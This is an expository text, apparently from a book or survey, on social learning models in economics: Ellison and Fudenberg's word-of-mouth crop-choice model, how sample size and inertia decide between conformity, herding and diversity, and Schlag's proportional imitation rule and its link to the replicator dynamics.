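Barley's growers next season come from three sources. A fraction 1 − α of the present growers do not reconsider. Of the fraction α who do, nearly all hear only about wheat, and each keeps barley with probability q. Finally, some wheat growers convert. Since a fraction α of the valley asks N questions each, every barley grower is questioned by αN people on average, almost all of whom grow wheat, and each of them switches with probability q. Altogether,

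γ = 1 − α + αq + αNq = 1 − α + α(N + 1)q.

Wu derives a similarly structured condition in a more abstract setting. A rare option spreads if its exposure per current user, multiplied by the chance that a person who looks into it gets good news, exceeds the chance of good news about the common option. Wu's options have no good and bad seasons, so a rare option's growth rate near the extreme is steady, and its sign determines whether the option spreads. In the valley, γ changes with the weather, so Ellison and Fudenberg need the logarithm.

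The figures below are for equally good crops with η = 2, in a valley where everyone reconsiders every season (α = 1). The last column is the product of the two factors. A product below 1 means the average logarithm is negative.

| People asked (N) | γ after a good season | γ after a bad season | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.82 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
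| 10 | 10.69 | 0.31 | 3.32 |
| 50 | 49.78 | 1.22 | 60.5 |

A rare crop can die out if farmers ask four people but not if they ask five. The difference comes almost entirely from the good seasons, because a bad season is nearly as severe at N = 5 as at N = 1 and still wipes out about four fifths of the crop's share.

### Theorem 1

In Theorem 1, the options are equally good (p = 1/2), and each α has a critical sample size N*(α). The valley is certain to reach conformity if samples are smaller than this and stays diverse if they are larger.

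The proof relies mainly on Lemma 1. Because the crops are equally good, a rare crop has the same prospects whether it is barley or wheat. If the average of log γ is positive, neither crop can die out. If it is negative, a run of seasons favoring one crop will eventually bring that crop's share close to zero or one, and from there it has some chance of never coming back. If it does come back, another such run will follow. Since the chance of never coming back does not shrink with each run, the share must eventually stay near one end, and the valley finishes with one crop.

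The crop the valley settles on depends on luck and on how many farmers grew each crop at the start. When the crops are equally good, nobody is worse off. But as with Kirman's ants, an option's popularity is not evidence that it is better.

### How one good season brings a crop back

More communication makes people less alike, even though farmers who hear about more harvests agree more within a single season. The crop they favor changes from year to year, and large samples allow a nearly forgotten crop to recover quickly after it does well.

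Suppose 1 percent of the farmers in a valley grow barley, everyone reconsiders their crop, and η = 2. If each farmer asks one person, a good season raises barley's share to about 1.8 percent and a bad one lowers it to about 0.2 percent. If each asks forty people, about a third of the farmers hear about at least one barley harvest. After a good season, nearly all of those farmers plant barley, which raises its share to about 33 percent. A bad season lowers it only to 0.7 percent.

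The asymmetry arises because barley can lose only its current growers after a bad season, who are 1 percent of the valley, but after a good season it can gain any wheat grower who hears of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain the result the same way: with large samples, many users of the popular option hear about the unpopular one and may switch.

Large samples also soften the effect of bad seasons. When each farmer asks forty people, almost every barley grower who has a bad year gives up the crop. But a few barley growers have lucky harvests, and about forty other farmers ask each of them. Those lucky harvests persuade wheat growers to switch, so about forty of every forty-one barley growers in the following season are converts from wheat.

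When samples are large enough, the rare crop gains more of these converts than it loses users, so its share grows even in a season that favours its rival. This happens once (N + 1)q exceeds 1 in a bad season, which requires a sample of about 40 for η = 2 and about 5 for η = 1. Above that size, the share moves back from the extremes whatever the weather. Inertia does not affect this threshold, because α changes only how far the share moves, not the direction.

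The farmers who bring barley back after a bad season misread what the weather did, because each has compared one lucky harvest with an average of forty. Bikhchandani and colleagues object to this feature of the rule. They argue that a farmer whose sample splits 99 to 1 could reasonably take the imbalance as nearly conclusive evidence for the popular option, and that a rule that allowed for this would work against diversity. Farmers following the rule also respond to a comparison in the same way however noisy it is. With a hundred harvests split evenly between the crops, the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.2σ; with a 99 to 1 split, it is about σ, five times as large.

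When the crops are equally good, this carelessness does no harm, and a farmer who followed the 99 would be mistaking an accident for a sign of quality. The objection matters when one crop is better, and the popularity weighting in the 1993 model is one way to address it.

### Inertia helps the rare crop

Theorem 1 makes the critical size depend on α. Multiplying the good-season factor by the bad-season factor and rearranging shows how. Conformity requires

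N − 1 < α[N − (N + 1)²q(1 − q)],

where q can be taken from either kind of season, since the two values add up to 1. A larger α makes the condition easier to satisfy, so the critical size rises as more people reconsider.

With N = 1, the left side is zero and the right side is positive for any η above zero, so a valley where farmers ask one neighbour always reaches conformity. For larger samples, the condition can hold only if N is below 1/(1 − α). Therefore, if half of the farmers or fewer reconsider each season, asking two people is enough to keep both crops going. The table gives the largest sample size at which the valley reaches conformity.

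| Share who reconsider (α) | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Inertia protects a rare crop because growers who do not reconsider keep planting it through bad seasons. With N = 4 and η = 2, a bad season leaves barley with 18 percent of its former share if everyone reconsiders, but with 59 percent if only half do. A good season also raises barley's share less when only half reconsider, 2.9-fold instead of 4.8-fold, but one good and one bad season together now multiply the share by 1.72 instead of 0.89.

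Inertia helps a rare crop survive by reducing the fluctuations that can drive its share to zero. When N exceeds 1, the rare crop's share grows on average, because the mean of γ is 1 + α(N − 1)/2. The share can then converge to zero only if the fluctuations are large enough to outweigh this average gain. As α becomes small, the gain shrinks in proportion to α but the damage from fluctuations shrinks in proportion to α², so the gain outweighs the damage. At N = 1 there is no average gain, and even small fluctuations eventually drive the share to zero.

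### Shared and individual luck

The critical size also rises with η, as the rows of the table show. When shared weather dominates, almost everyone who compares the crops reaches the same verdict. In a bad season nearly all of them turn against the rare crop, and only large samples make its gains in good seasons big enough to offset the loss. When individual luck dominates, many farmers misjudge the season, and their errors keep a few of them on the losing crop. Individual luck therefore helps keep both crops in the valley, much as inertia does.

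In the valley introduced at the start, weather was worth 10 bushels and individual luck had a standard deviation of 20, so η = 1/2. If wet and dry years were equally common there, asking two people would be enough for a rare crop to increase its share every year.

Oyarzun and Ruf (2012), in *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates*, found the same difference between a sample of one and larger samples by another route. They proved general convergence results for processes in which the better option's expected gain is always at least some fixed multiple of x(1 − x). Ellison and Fudenberg's model has this property for N = 1 when one option is better, as the simplified equation for N = 1 shows. Oyarzun and Ruf report that the property fails for larger samples, so their results don't cover those cases. The growth factor suggests that it fails because, when nearly everyone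 grows the better crop, a large sample helps the few who grow the worse one win converts, and the better crop's expected share can fall.

### How long is the long run?

Both halves of Theorem 1 describe long-run outcomes, but the time needed to approach them varies widely. With α = 0.1, η = 2 and farmers who ask one neighbour, a rare crop is certain to lose ground over time, but its typical share takes nearly 200 years to halve. With η = 1/2, halving takes about 1,800 years. So although the valley converges mathematically to a single crop, both crops would still be grown there in any given century.

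Recovery is much faster. If the same farmers ask four people and η = 2, a rare crop typically doubles its share about every six years. Asking a few more neighbours changes how fast market shares move as well as the final outcome.

Diversity does not require a stable mix. With large samples, the share fluctuates much as it does in the 1993 model, and without inertia the valley swings from one crop to the other. If farmers start evenly split, with η = 2 and samples of forty, one season that favours barley leaves fewer than one in a billion planting wheat.

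With a continuum of farmers, wheat can fall to a one-in-a-billion share and still recover after a few seasons that favour it. In a real valley, a share that small would mean nobody grew wheat, and under the must-see rule it would never return. Any finite population that follows these rules will eventually lose one of its crops, because a long enough run of bad luck can always remove the last grower. With substantial inertia and many farmers, this could take so long that the continuum is a good approximation. Without inertia, the model's prediction of diversity depends on crops surviving at shares smaller than a single farmer.

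## When word of mouth leads everyone to the better option

When the two crops were equally good, it did not matter which one the valley settled on. Now suppose the weather favours barley in more than half of seasons (p above 1/2), so barley is better on average. Farmers follow the same rule as before. Theorem 2 in Ellison and Fudenberg's 1995 paper gives the conditions under which the whole valley ends up growing barley.

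### The three regions of Theorem 2

Whether a crop can die out again depends on its average log growth when it is rare. Let γ₊ be a rare crop's growth factor in a season that favours it, and γ₋ its growth factor in a season that favours its rival. These factors are the same for both crops, but barley gets the good seasons more often. The average log growth is therefore

- p · log γ₊ + (1 − p) · log γ₋ for rare barley;
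- (1 − p) · log γ₊ + p · log γ₋ for rare wheat.

If barley's rate is positive and wheat's is negative, only wheat can die out, so the valley always ends up with barley. This is efficient social learning. If both rates are positive, neither crop can die out, and diversity lasts. If both are negative, the valley can end up with either crop alone, which is inefficient herding. Barley's rate is always higher than wheat's, so wheat is never certain to be the only survivor.

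A rearrangement shows two forces at work. Barley's rate equals C + A and wheat's equals C − A, where

C = ½(log γ₊ + log γ₋) and A = (p − ½)(log γ₊ − log γ₋).

C is the rate at which a rare crop would spread if the crops were equally good, and it does not depend on p. It is negative for samples below the critical size N*, which move the valley towards conformity, and positive for larger samples, which move it towards diversity. A comes from barley's better payoff, and it raises barley's rate by exactly as much as it lowers wheat's. Learning is efficient when A is larger than the absolute value of C, because the payoff advantage then outweighs the effect of sample size.

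### Three valleys

The three valleys below all have p = 0.6 and η = 2, where η is the size of the weather effect relative to individual luck. As in the earlier example, the weather effect could be 10 bushels an acre and the standard deviation of individual luck 5. Barley then yields 2 bushels an acre more on average.

| People asked (N) | Share who reconsider (α) | C | A | Rare barley (C + A) | Rare wheat (C − A) | Long-run outcome |
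|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.014 | 0.034 | +0.020 | −0.048 | Everyone grows barley |
| 10 | 0.2 | +0.465 | 0.123 | +0.587 | +0.342 | Both crops survive |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.428 | 0.199 | −0.230 | −0.627 | Everyone grows one crop, which may be wheat |

In the first valley, a good season multiplies a rare crop's share by 1.17 and a bad one multiplies it by 0.83. In ten typical seasons, six favour barley and four favour wheat. Over those ten seasons, barley's share would grow by about 22 percent if barley were the rare crop, whereas wheat's share would shrink by about 38 percent if wheat were the rare one.

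In the second valley, farmers ask ten people. A good season now nearly triples a rare crop's share, while a bad one still cuts it by only about 14 percent. Four good seasons in ten are enough for wheat's share to grow thirtyfold from a very low level, so the farmers never get rid of it.

The third valley has the same small samples as the first but much less inertia. A bad season cuts a rare crop's share by three quarters, and a good one raises it by only three quarters. After six good seasons and four bad ones, rare barley has about a tenth of its original share. Small samples therefore lead everyone to adopt the correct action only if there is enough inertia, a condition missing from Bikhchandani and colleagues' summary of the model.

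A gambler can go broke in the same way on a favourable bet. With one neighbour and η = 2, each season multiplies rare barley's share by 1 + 0.84α or 1 − 0.84α, just as an even-money bet multiplies the money of someone who stakes a fraction 0.84α of it. If she wins 60 percent of the time, staking 17 percent of her money each time makes her richer in the long run, but staking 76 percent ruins her. In the valley, the dividing line is at α of about 0.46, above which a run of bad weather can eliminate the better crop.

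Barley still has the advantage in the third valley because its expected share rises every year, so its chance of taking over is higher than its starting share. If half the farmers grow it at the start, for example, its chance of taking over is more than half.

Oyarzun and Ruf use their general convergence theorem to reach the same conclusion about one-neighbour samples. The population may herd on the worse option, but the probability of this goes to zero when there is enough inertia. They explain that over many small steps the expected gains add up while the random deviations partly cancel, so the total movement is less noisy relative to its direction than one large step would be.

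They also show that it isn't necessary to know how much inertia is enough. If the steps shrink over time to a half of their original size, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the better option wins with probability one. But this can take so long that the guarantee is almost useless in practice. In a valley with N = 1, p = 0.6 and η = 2, where everyone would otherwise reconsider each year, barley's expected share would take more than a million seasons to rise from 1 percent to 10 percent.

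### The one sample size that works for every p

If the sample size is N*, C is zero. Rare barley grows at rate A and rare wheat shrinks at the same rate, so learning is efficient however small barley's advantage is. No other sample size has this property. When barley's advantage is small enough, both crops shrink when rare if C is negative, and the valley may herd on wheat, while both grow when rare if C is positive, so wheat survives.

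N* is usually not a whole number, so farmers can only come close to it. With α = 1 and η = 2, it lies between four and five. If farmers ask four people, they all end up growing barley whenever it does better in more than about 52 percent of seasons. If they ask five, the threshold is about 52.5 percent. Sample size matters less when barley's advantage is larger. At p = 0.6, farmers may herd on wheat if they ask one or two people, but they all end up growing barley if they ask between three and seven. If they ask eight or more, both crops persist.

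N* plays much the same role as m = σ in the 1993 model, the popularity weight that leads everyone to the better crop however small its advantage. In both models, the rule must favour the common crop enough for the valley to settle on one crop, but not so much that a better new crop cannot spread. The 1993 model strikes this balance with an explicit weight, while the word-of-mouth model does so indirectly through the sample size, because farmers who ask only a few people rarely hear about a rare crop.

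This also limits the practical value of the result. Nobody in the valley chooses N to make C equal to zero. A farmer who could ask ten people instead of one would normally want to, because she would learn more about this season and her choice has no effect on the valley as a whole.

### Why very large samples never get everyone to agree

No advantage is large enough to overcome the effect of large samples, even if barley does better in every season (p = 1).

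As N increases, A approaches a limit. For η = 2, A never exceeds about 1.9, because when N is large, log γ₊ − log γ₋ depends only on how much more often a lone harvest wins in a good season than in a bad one. C grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of N, because each grower of the rare crop tells more people about it as N increases. Beyond some sample size, C therefore exceeds A, and both crops survive.

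With p = 1 and η = 2, a lone wheat harvest still beats the average of many barley harvests about 2 percent of the time, by luck. If each farmer asks 100 people, every wheat grower talks to about 100 others, and on average more than two farmers who are reconsidering their crop would choose wheat for each wheat grower who needs replacing. Wheat therefore spreads when it is very rare. As it becomes more common, farmers start to hear of two or three wheat harvests at once, whose average is much less likely to beat barley, so wheat settles at about 0.9 percent of the valley.

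The valley's farmers never fully agree, but they lose less than one percent of barley's advantage, so it would be misleading to call this a failure of social learning. The outcome is much worse when the weather changes from year to year. With p = 0.6, the farmers in the second valley grow barley on average only a little more than 60 percent of the time, so they lose more than a third of its advantage.

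### A sample split 99 to 1

Bikhchandani and colleagues object that the rule ignores a sample split 99 to 1. Their objection is stronger now that one crop is better, because the 99 farmers may be growing barley for a good reason.

In *Word-of-mouth learning*, Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004) examine how much damage this neglect does by applying the 1995 rule in a setting where each person chooses only once and one option is permanently better, with no changing weather. If people who hear about both options correctly identify the better one with probability g, a fraction 1 − g of them choose the worse one. When nearly everyone uses the better option, each user of the worse one appears in N samples on average, so the worse option spreads whenever N(1 − g) is above 1. With samples of six, it spreads even if people's comparisons are right 80 percent of the time, since 6 × 0.2 = 1.2.

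The people in their own model are Bayesian and take popularity into account. For them, larger samples favour convergence, which is the opposite of the 1995 result. This suggests that the 1995 result depends heavily on farmers ignoring popularity.

A simple correction could change the outcome in the second valley. Suppose farmers still ask ten people, but those who hear of only one harvest of the rare crop now plant it only if it beat the average of the other ten harvests by some margin. If the margin is between about 13.5 and 15 bushels, barley spreads when rare and wheat declines when rare, so everyone ends up growing barley. Wheat survives if the margin is 13 bushels or less, and with a margin of 16, even barley dies out when it is rare.

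So the objection is right that large samples can work if farmers pay attention to counts. But the margin has to be larger than the 10 bushels that the weather accounts for, and only a narrow range of margins works. If every farmer treated a lopsided sample as conclusive, none who saw one would try the rare crop, and a better new crop could not spread. Whether the 99 are good evidence depends on whether they chose barley because of its harvests or because other people were growing it.

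Bikhchandani and colleagues note that Ellison and Fudenberg consider a related effect, popularity weighting. If farmers ask only one neighbour, it makes no difference whether they consider how many reports they have of each crop, because a farmer who grows wheat and hears of one barley harvest has one report of each and no majority.

Banerjee and Fudenberg also partly defend the original rule. It improves outcomes when the population is far from full adoption of the better option, and goes wrong only near full adoption. To avoid the mistake there, people would need to know how market share is related to quality. They may lack the information for this, or may not know how to process it, so they could plausibly use the rule even if it looks poor to someone who understands the whole system.

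### When people report on different years

The farmers in the basic model also talk only about last season, so asking more people cannot correct for that season's weather. If people report on many different past seasons, farmers who ask one neighbour no longer risk herding on the worse crop.

A simplified version of the third valley, the one where farmers may herd on wheat, shows why. Suppose each harvest that a farmer compares comes from a randomly chosen past season, and the weather affects only barley. Barley then wins a comparison between one barley harvest and one wheat harvest with probability

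0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.58.

This probability is the same every year. The shared luck of one season is now part of the individual luck in each report, so it averages out across the valley. While barley is rare, its share grows by a steady 15 percent a year instead of rising or falling by three quarters. It goes from 1 percent to half of the valley in a little over thirty seasons. The same reasoning applies for any p above 1/2 and any amount of inertia, because barley wins more than half of the comparisons every year.

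Large samples now help too. Under the same simplified assumptions, with α = 0.2, wheat keeps roughly 13 percent of the valley if each farmer asks 100 people and about 3 percent if each asks 1,000. If everyone reported only on last season, wheat would average about 40 percent with samples that large. Some wheat survives at both sample sizes because farmers who hear of only a few wheat harvests can still be misled by them.

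Short memory therefore explains most of the harm that large samples do to average harvests, but not the failure to reach complete agreement. This is reassuring for practices with a long local history, where an older neighbour can describe the drought of twenty years ago. It is less reassuring for a new product, which nobody has yet used in more than one kind of year.

### Trying something nobody has mentioned

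Under the must-see rule, a farmer who hears only about barley plants barley again. Small samples produce conformity only because this rule allows the last few growers of a crop to abandon it without anyone replacing them.

Even a little experimentation changes the result. Suppose that 1 percent of the farmers who reconsider each year plant the crop they would otherwise have rejected, to see how it does. In the first valley, where everyone would have ended up growing barley, wheat now keeps an average share of about 6 percent, which slightly reduces the harvest. In the third valley, farmers can no longer be locked into the wrong crop forever, because if barley vanishes, someone will eventually try it again.

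The must-see rule is more realistic for products that people may not know about, such as a contraceptive or a piece of software, because people cannot adopt something they have never heard of. Wheat growers already know that barley exists, and some will try it without a neighbour's recommendation. For familiar options, the model's result that everyone makes the same choice is best read as meaning that a large majority does.

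### Convergence and average harvests

Theorem 2 ranks sample sizes by where the valley ends up, but farmers also care about their harvests along the way. Taking those harvests into account can produce quite a different ranking.

The first two valleys differ only in whether farmers ask one neighbour or ten. If barley is new and only 1 percent of farmers grow it, it typically takes nearly two hundred seasons to reach half of the one-neighbour valley. Changing the amount of inertia would hardly help. Even at the best value of α, about 0.24, barley's share typically grows by only 2 percent a season while it is rare, so it needs some 34 seasons to double. With ten neighbours, barley becomes common within about a decade, and its share then fluctuates around a little over 60 percent. The ten-neighbour valley therefore has better harvests for roughly two centuries, even though it never switches completely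 to barley.

If half of the farmers grow barley at the start, the result reverses. The one-neighbour valley typically passes 60 percent barley in about a dozen seasons and 90 percent in about 55, while the ten-neighbour valley keeps switching back and forth with the weather. Asking few people hinders the better option's early spread but helps it take over once it is well established.

In Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, the quality difference between the options never changes, so every report is evidence about the same difference. If the sample size N is large enough, the expected payoff of every new generation is as close as one likes to what it would be if people knew which option was better, because a person with enough reports on both options can ignore popularity and compare the payoffs. This argument for large samples is weaker in the valley, where even a thousand reports on last season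 describe only one year's weather.

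## Which copying rule should a person use? Schlag's proportional imitation

Ellison and Fudenberg give their farmers a rule and work out what happens in the valley when they follow it. The economist Karl Schlag instead asks, in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (1998), which rule a person should want if she sees one other person's choice and payoff, remembers nothing from earlier rounds, and has no idea how good the options are. His answer is that she should copy only people who did better than she did, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

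### A rule that never expects to lose

In Schlag's model every payoff lies between a lowest value L and a highest value H, and everyone knows both. Each option has its own distribution of payoffs within those bounds. Payoffs are independent, so people face idiosyncratic shocks but no common ones. After each round everyone observes one other person, and any two people are equally likely to observe each other. A rule gives the probability of each possible next choice, based on the person's own option and payoff and those they observed.

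In his 1996 working paper of the same title, Schlag calls a rule *improving* if the expected payoff never falls from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and market shares. For an individual, this means that a newcomer who takes over the place and option of a randomly chosen member can expect her next choice to be at least as good on average as the option she inherited. For a population, it means that the average payoff is not expected to fall if everyone uses the same rule. Schlag shows that the two conditions are equivalent.

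The requirement is strict, because a rule fails it by doing harm in even one environment, however far-fetched. Schlag defends the requirement by arguing that anyone who picks a rule that fails it is betting that good results in other environments will make up for the harm, and a person who knows nothing about the options has no basis for that bet. Someone who knows something about them might reasonably make it.

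Two useless rules pass the test. One is never to switch, and the other is always to switch to the observed person's option, which on average leaves the share of people using each option unchanged. No rule that sometimes tries an unobserved option can pass, since all the unobserved options might yield L every time. This holds even for someone who has just received L and seen another user of the same option receive L, because both may have been unlucky. Schlag therefore derives imitation from the test, whereas Ellison and Fudenberg assumed it.

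### Where copying whoever did better goes wrong

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 0.6 four times in five and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.48 and A is slightly better on average.

If people copy whoever did better, an A user who observes a B user switches with probability 0.8, and a B user who observes an A user switches with probability 0.2. The net flow towards B, the worse option, is 0.6. In a large population where everyone reconsiders each round, A's market share falls from 90 percent to about 6 percent in eight rounds.

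Schlag's example shows the opposite bias. Suppose a safe option always pays 0.3, and a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The gamble is better on average, but it loses six comparisons out of ten, so people abandon it. People who copy whoever did better respond to how often an option wins and ignore the size of the win. Ellison and Fudenberg noticed the same bias towards a higher median in their 1993 rule.

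The rule does no harm when luck has the same distribution around each option's average, because the better option then has the higher payoff in at least half of the comparisons. The 1995 word-of-mouth model meets this condition within any one season, so when its farmers ask one neighbour and herd on the worse crop, the common shocks are the cause.

### Why the response has to be proportional

Schlag's central theorem describes every improving rule. Take a person who received x from option i and another who received y from option j. A rule is improving if and only if it never leads anyone to an unobserved option and, for every such pair,

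(probability that the first switches to j) − (probability that the second switches to i) = r · (y − x),

where r is a constant between 0 and 1/(H − L). It may differ between pairs of options but not between payoffs.

The example shows why the line must be straight. Suppose B pays 0.6 with probability 5/6 instead of 4/5, so that both options average 0.5. An improving rule could not move people towards A if B were any better, or towards B if it were any worse, so at exactly 5/6 the two flows must balance. B pays 0.1 more than A five times as often as it pays 0.5 less, so a difference of 0.5 must make a person five times as likely to switch as a difference of 0.1. Repeating the argument with other payoffs rules out every response except a proportional one.

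The simplest rule of this kind is *proportional imitation*. A person who observes someone who did better copies them with probability (y − x)/(H − L), and otherwise never copies. In the original example, an A user who observes a B user now switches with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and a B user who observes an A user switches with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The net flow is 0.02 towards A, which equals the difference between the averages. Nobody in the population knows either average, but the population still moves towards the action with the higher one, because each payoff's effect on switching is its frequency multiplied by the strength of the response to it.

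Proportionality also helps with common shocks, which Schlag leaves out. The drought-resistant seed of the 1993 model yields 5 bushels less than ordinary seed in three years out of four and 30 more in the fourth. If harvests range from 0 to 100 bushels and every farmer asks one neighbour each year, proportional imitation multiplies the resistant seed's share, while it is small, by 0.95 in an ordinary year and by 1.3 in a drought. The share therefore grows by about 11 percent over three ordinary years and one drought. When ordinary seed is rare, its share shrinks by about 19 percent over the same four years. The valley ends up with the better seed, which popularity weighting could not achieve.

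### Choosing among the improving rules

When two people with different options observe each other, an improving rule raises their combined expected payoff by r times the square of the difference between the options' average payoffs. A larger r is therefore better in every environment. The best rules, which Schlag calls dominant, all have r = 1/(H − L) and differ only in how much switching they cause. The example illustrates this with three rules.

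| Rule | A user who observes B switches | B user who observes A switches | Net flow towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy whoever did better | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Proportional imitation | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Proportional reviewing | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 |

Under proportional reviewing, a person who received x adopts the other person's option with probability (H − x)/(H − L), regardless of the other person's payoff. If the only payoffs are 0 and 1, she switches whenever she gets 0, as Smallwood and Conlisk's consumers at σ = 1 copy a random user after a breakdown. Their result that this crude copying leads to the best product is thus a case of Schlag's theorem.

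Schlag prefers proportional imitation because it is the only dominant rule that never copies a worse result. It also causes the least switching and the least random variation in the population's average payoff. Lower variation can decide whether a small group's choice spreads. If ten people in a large group use A and members revise one at a time, a short calculation gives A about an 89 percent chance of taking over under proportional imitation, but only about 32 percent under proportional reviewing. The slight drift toward A is the same under both rules, but proportional reviewing adds far more random movement.

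The theorem is also relevant to the old objection that nobody would keep a rule of thumb that served them badly. Schlag describes joint work with Jonas Björnerstedt in which rules spread according to their success. In the example, if everyone copies whoever did better, the population drifts to B, and a few people who always choose A earn more than the rest, so their rule spreads. If the population instead uses an improving rule with r above zero, those few gain no lasting advantage, because the others reach A before the rule of always choosing A becomes common.

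### From one person's rule to the replicator dynamics

Let x be A's market share in a very large population. As in the 1995 model with one neighbour, a fraction x(1 − x) of people use A and observe a B user, and an equal fraction do the reverse. Under proportional imitation, the difference between the two flows is therefore

x(next round) = x + x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)/(H − L),

where π_A and π_B are the average payoffs. With any number of options, the share pᵢ of option i follows

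pᵢ(next round) = pᵢ + pᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/(H − L),

where π̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. This is a discrete version of the *replicator dynamics*, a standard equation in evolutionary game theory, in which an option's share grows at a rate proportional to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. (Computer scientists use a close relative, the multiplicative weights method.) The pᵢ at the front reflects the must-see rule's bias towards common options, which Hedlund and Oyarzun call an implicit popularity weighting.

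The equation contains no randomness, although each individual switch is random. In a population of N people, the random part of each round's change is of order 1/√N, so it shrinks as N grows. Schlag proves that over any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population stays arbitrarily close to the path given by the equation, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof does not cover an unlimited number of rounds, over which even a large population can drift far from that path.

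Other copying rules lead to less smooth equations. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, study mixed populations in which the person revising always adopts the option of the current highest earners. A tiny change in payoffs can then reverse everyone's choice, and in a finite population the shares may fluctuate forever. They prove that these fluctuations, measured as fractions of the population, shrink to zero as the population grows. However, a population can still settle on the worse option, as it does in the example, where copying whoever did better leads it to B.

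### Small groups and shrinking steps

In a finite population, the better option, A, can still die out by chance under proportional imitation. If only one person in a large group uses A and members revise one at a time, A dies out about four times in five. Once nobody uses A, no improving rule can bring it back.

Oyarzun and Ruf fix this with the same shrinking steps that prevent herding in the one-neighbour valley. Each person chooses at random according to her own probabilities, and after observing someone she moves those probabilities only part of the way towards the ones Schlag's rule gives. Proportional imitation meets the condition of their general theorem, so with these steps the whole population converges on the best option with probability one.

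They argue that shrinking responses are realistic because people tend to react more strongly to early experience than to later experience. They cite, for example, evidence that younger investors adjust their retirement saving more than older ones in response to their own returns. But with a gap of 0.02, raising A's expected share from 10 to 90 percent on this schedule would take something like 10⁹⁵ rounds.

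Their theorem covers the 1995 word-of-mouth model only when farmers ask one neighbour, and Schlag's work on larger samples helps to explain why.

### Seeing two people

In *Which one should I imitate?* (1996), Schlag lets each person observe two others. "Imitate the best average", which he attributes to Ellison and Fudenberg among others, is not an improving rule here either.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0.2 and a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, so the gamble is better on average. Three people observe one another, two of whom chose the safe option and one the gamble. The gambler switches with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25, so on average 0.75 people leave the gamble and 0.5 join it. With two gamblers and one person on the safe option, the gap is larger, with about 1.13 leaving and 0.44 joining on average.

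The problem can also arise when both options are risky. Suppose luck is normally distributed with the same spread for both options and there are no common shocks. Under the growth condition of the 1995 model, a worse option that is very rare still gains users if a single result from it beats the average of two results from the better option more than a third of the time. This happens whenever the gap in quality is less than about half a standard deviation of individual luck.

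Schlag's replacement is the *adjusted proportional imitation rule*. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a person who received x and observes payoffs y and z copies the person who received y with probability

½(2 − z)(y − x) if y is above x, and 0 otherwise,

and treats the person who received z in the same way. Suppose she received 0.3 and the others received 0.7 and 0.1. She copies the first with probability 0.38. If she had picked one of the two at random and applied the one-person rule, that probability would have been 0.20. She never copies the person who received 0.1, but that low result makes her readier to copy the other one.

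The second observation helps only moderately. In a large population, the new rule multiplies the speed of the replicator dynamics by 2 − π̄, which is at most 2 and is largest when the average payoff is low. In the example of A and B, the gain is about 50 percent. There is also no longer a rule that beats all others everywhere. Schlag shows only that the adjusted rule is the best of those that never do worse than proportional imitation with one observation.

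Observing a second person matters more when payoffs depend on what other people do. Hofbauer and Schlag, in *Sophisticated Imitation in Cyclic Games*, study populations playing games such as Matching Pennies, where one side wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. When few people receive information at a time, long-run play comes close to the equilibrium if and only if people sample more than one other person. Alós-Ferrer and Schlag (2009), in *Imitation and Learning*, survey the wider literature on simple imitation rules.

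### Bounds, comparability and speed

Proportional imitation requires people to know the range of possible payoffs. Without bounds, any positive r would give a switching probability above one for a large enough payoff difference, so r would have to be zero and the only improving rules would be useless ones. Guessing the range too wide slows learning. Someone who thinks payoffs run from 0 to 10, for example, switches a tenth as often. Guessing it too narrow is worse. If people in the example believe payoffs can differ by at most 0.2, they switch half the time after seeing a lead of 0.1 and always after seeing one of 0.5. The flows become 0.40 towards B and 0.20 towards A, so the population again moves the wrong way.

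A weaker goal removes the need for bounds. *Monotone imitation* (Oyarzun and Ruf, 2009) shows that the response need not be proportional if one option is better in the stronger sense of being at least as likely as the other to exceed any given payoff. It is enough that net switching rises with the other person's payoff, falls with one's own, and treats the two options symmetrically. Such a response can level off for very large payoff differences. In the example, however, neither option is better in this sense, because B is more likely to exceed 0.5 and A is more likely to exceed 0.

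Each option must also be as good for the person copying as for the person being copied. Hedlund and Oyarzun give the example of a farmer who sees someone elsewhere profit from hybrid maize, but whose own farm is so remote that seed and fertilizer cost her much more. They note that when the best option differs between types of people, no rule can guarantee that average payoffs never fall.

Differences in experience are easier to handle. In *Social Learning between Groups* (2022), Schlag considers novices who observe a group in which more people already use the better option. Experienced people should never copy novices. Proportional imitation still improves the novices' payoffs, but they switch too seldom. They do better if they always copy someone who did better, and keep their own option when the other person did worse only with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs. Copying the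 experienced group blindly is a poor substitute for this rule if that group is barely ahead. When payoffs can only be 0 or 1, blind copying can lower payoffs by up to 1/4 a round compared with the best response to the true gap in experience, while the new rule lowers them by at most 1/27.

The remaining worry is that proportional imitation is slow. In the example, A takes about 220 rounds to spread from 10 to 90 percent of a large population, and it would take ten times as long if the gap between the options were 0.002. For a crop planted once a year, each round is a year, so the rule cannot describe how people find the better option within their lifetimes.

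But the rule is slow only when the wrong choice loses little. If d is the payoff gap between the options, the average person loses (1 − x)d a round compared with always using A. Over the whole transition, this adds up to roughly (H − L) · ln(1/x₀), where x₀ is A's initial share, so the total does not depend on d. It is about 0.7 times the payoff range per person if A starts with half the users and about 4.6 times the range if A starts with 1 percent. Losses are therefore large mainly when the better option starts with very few users.

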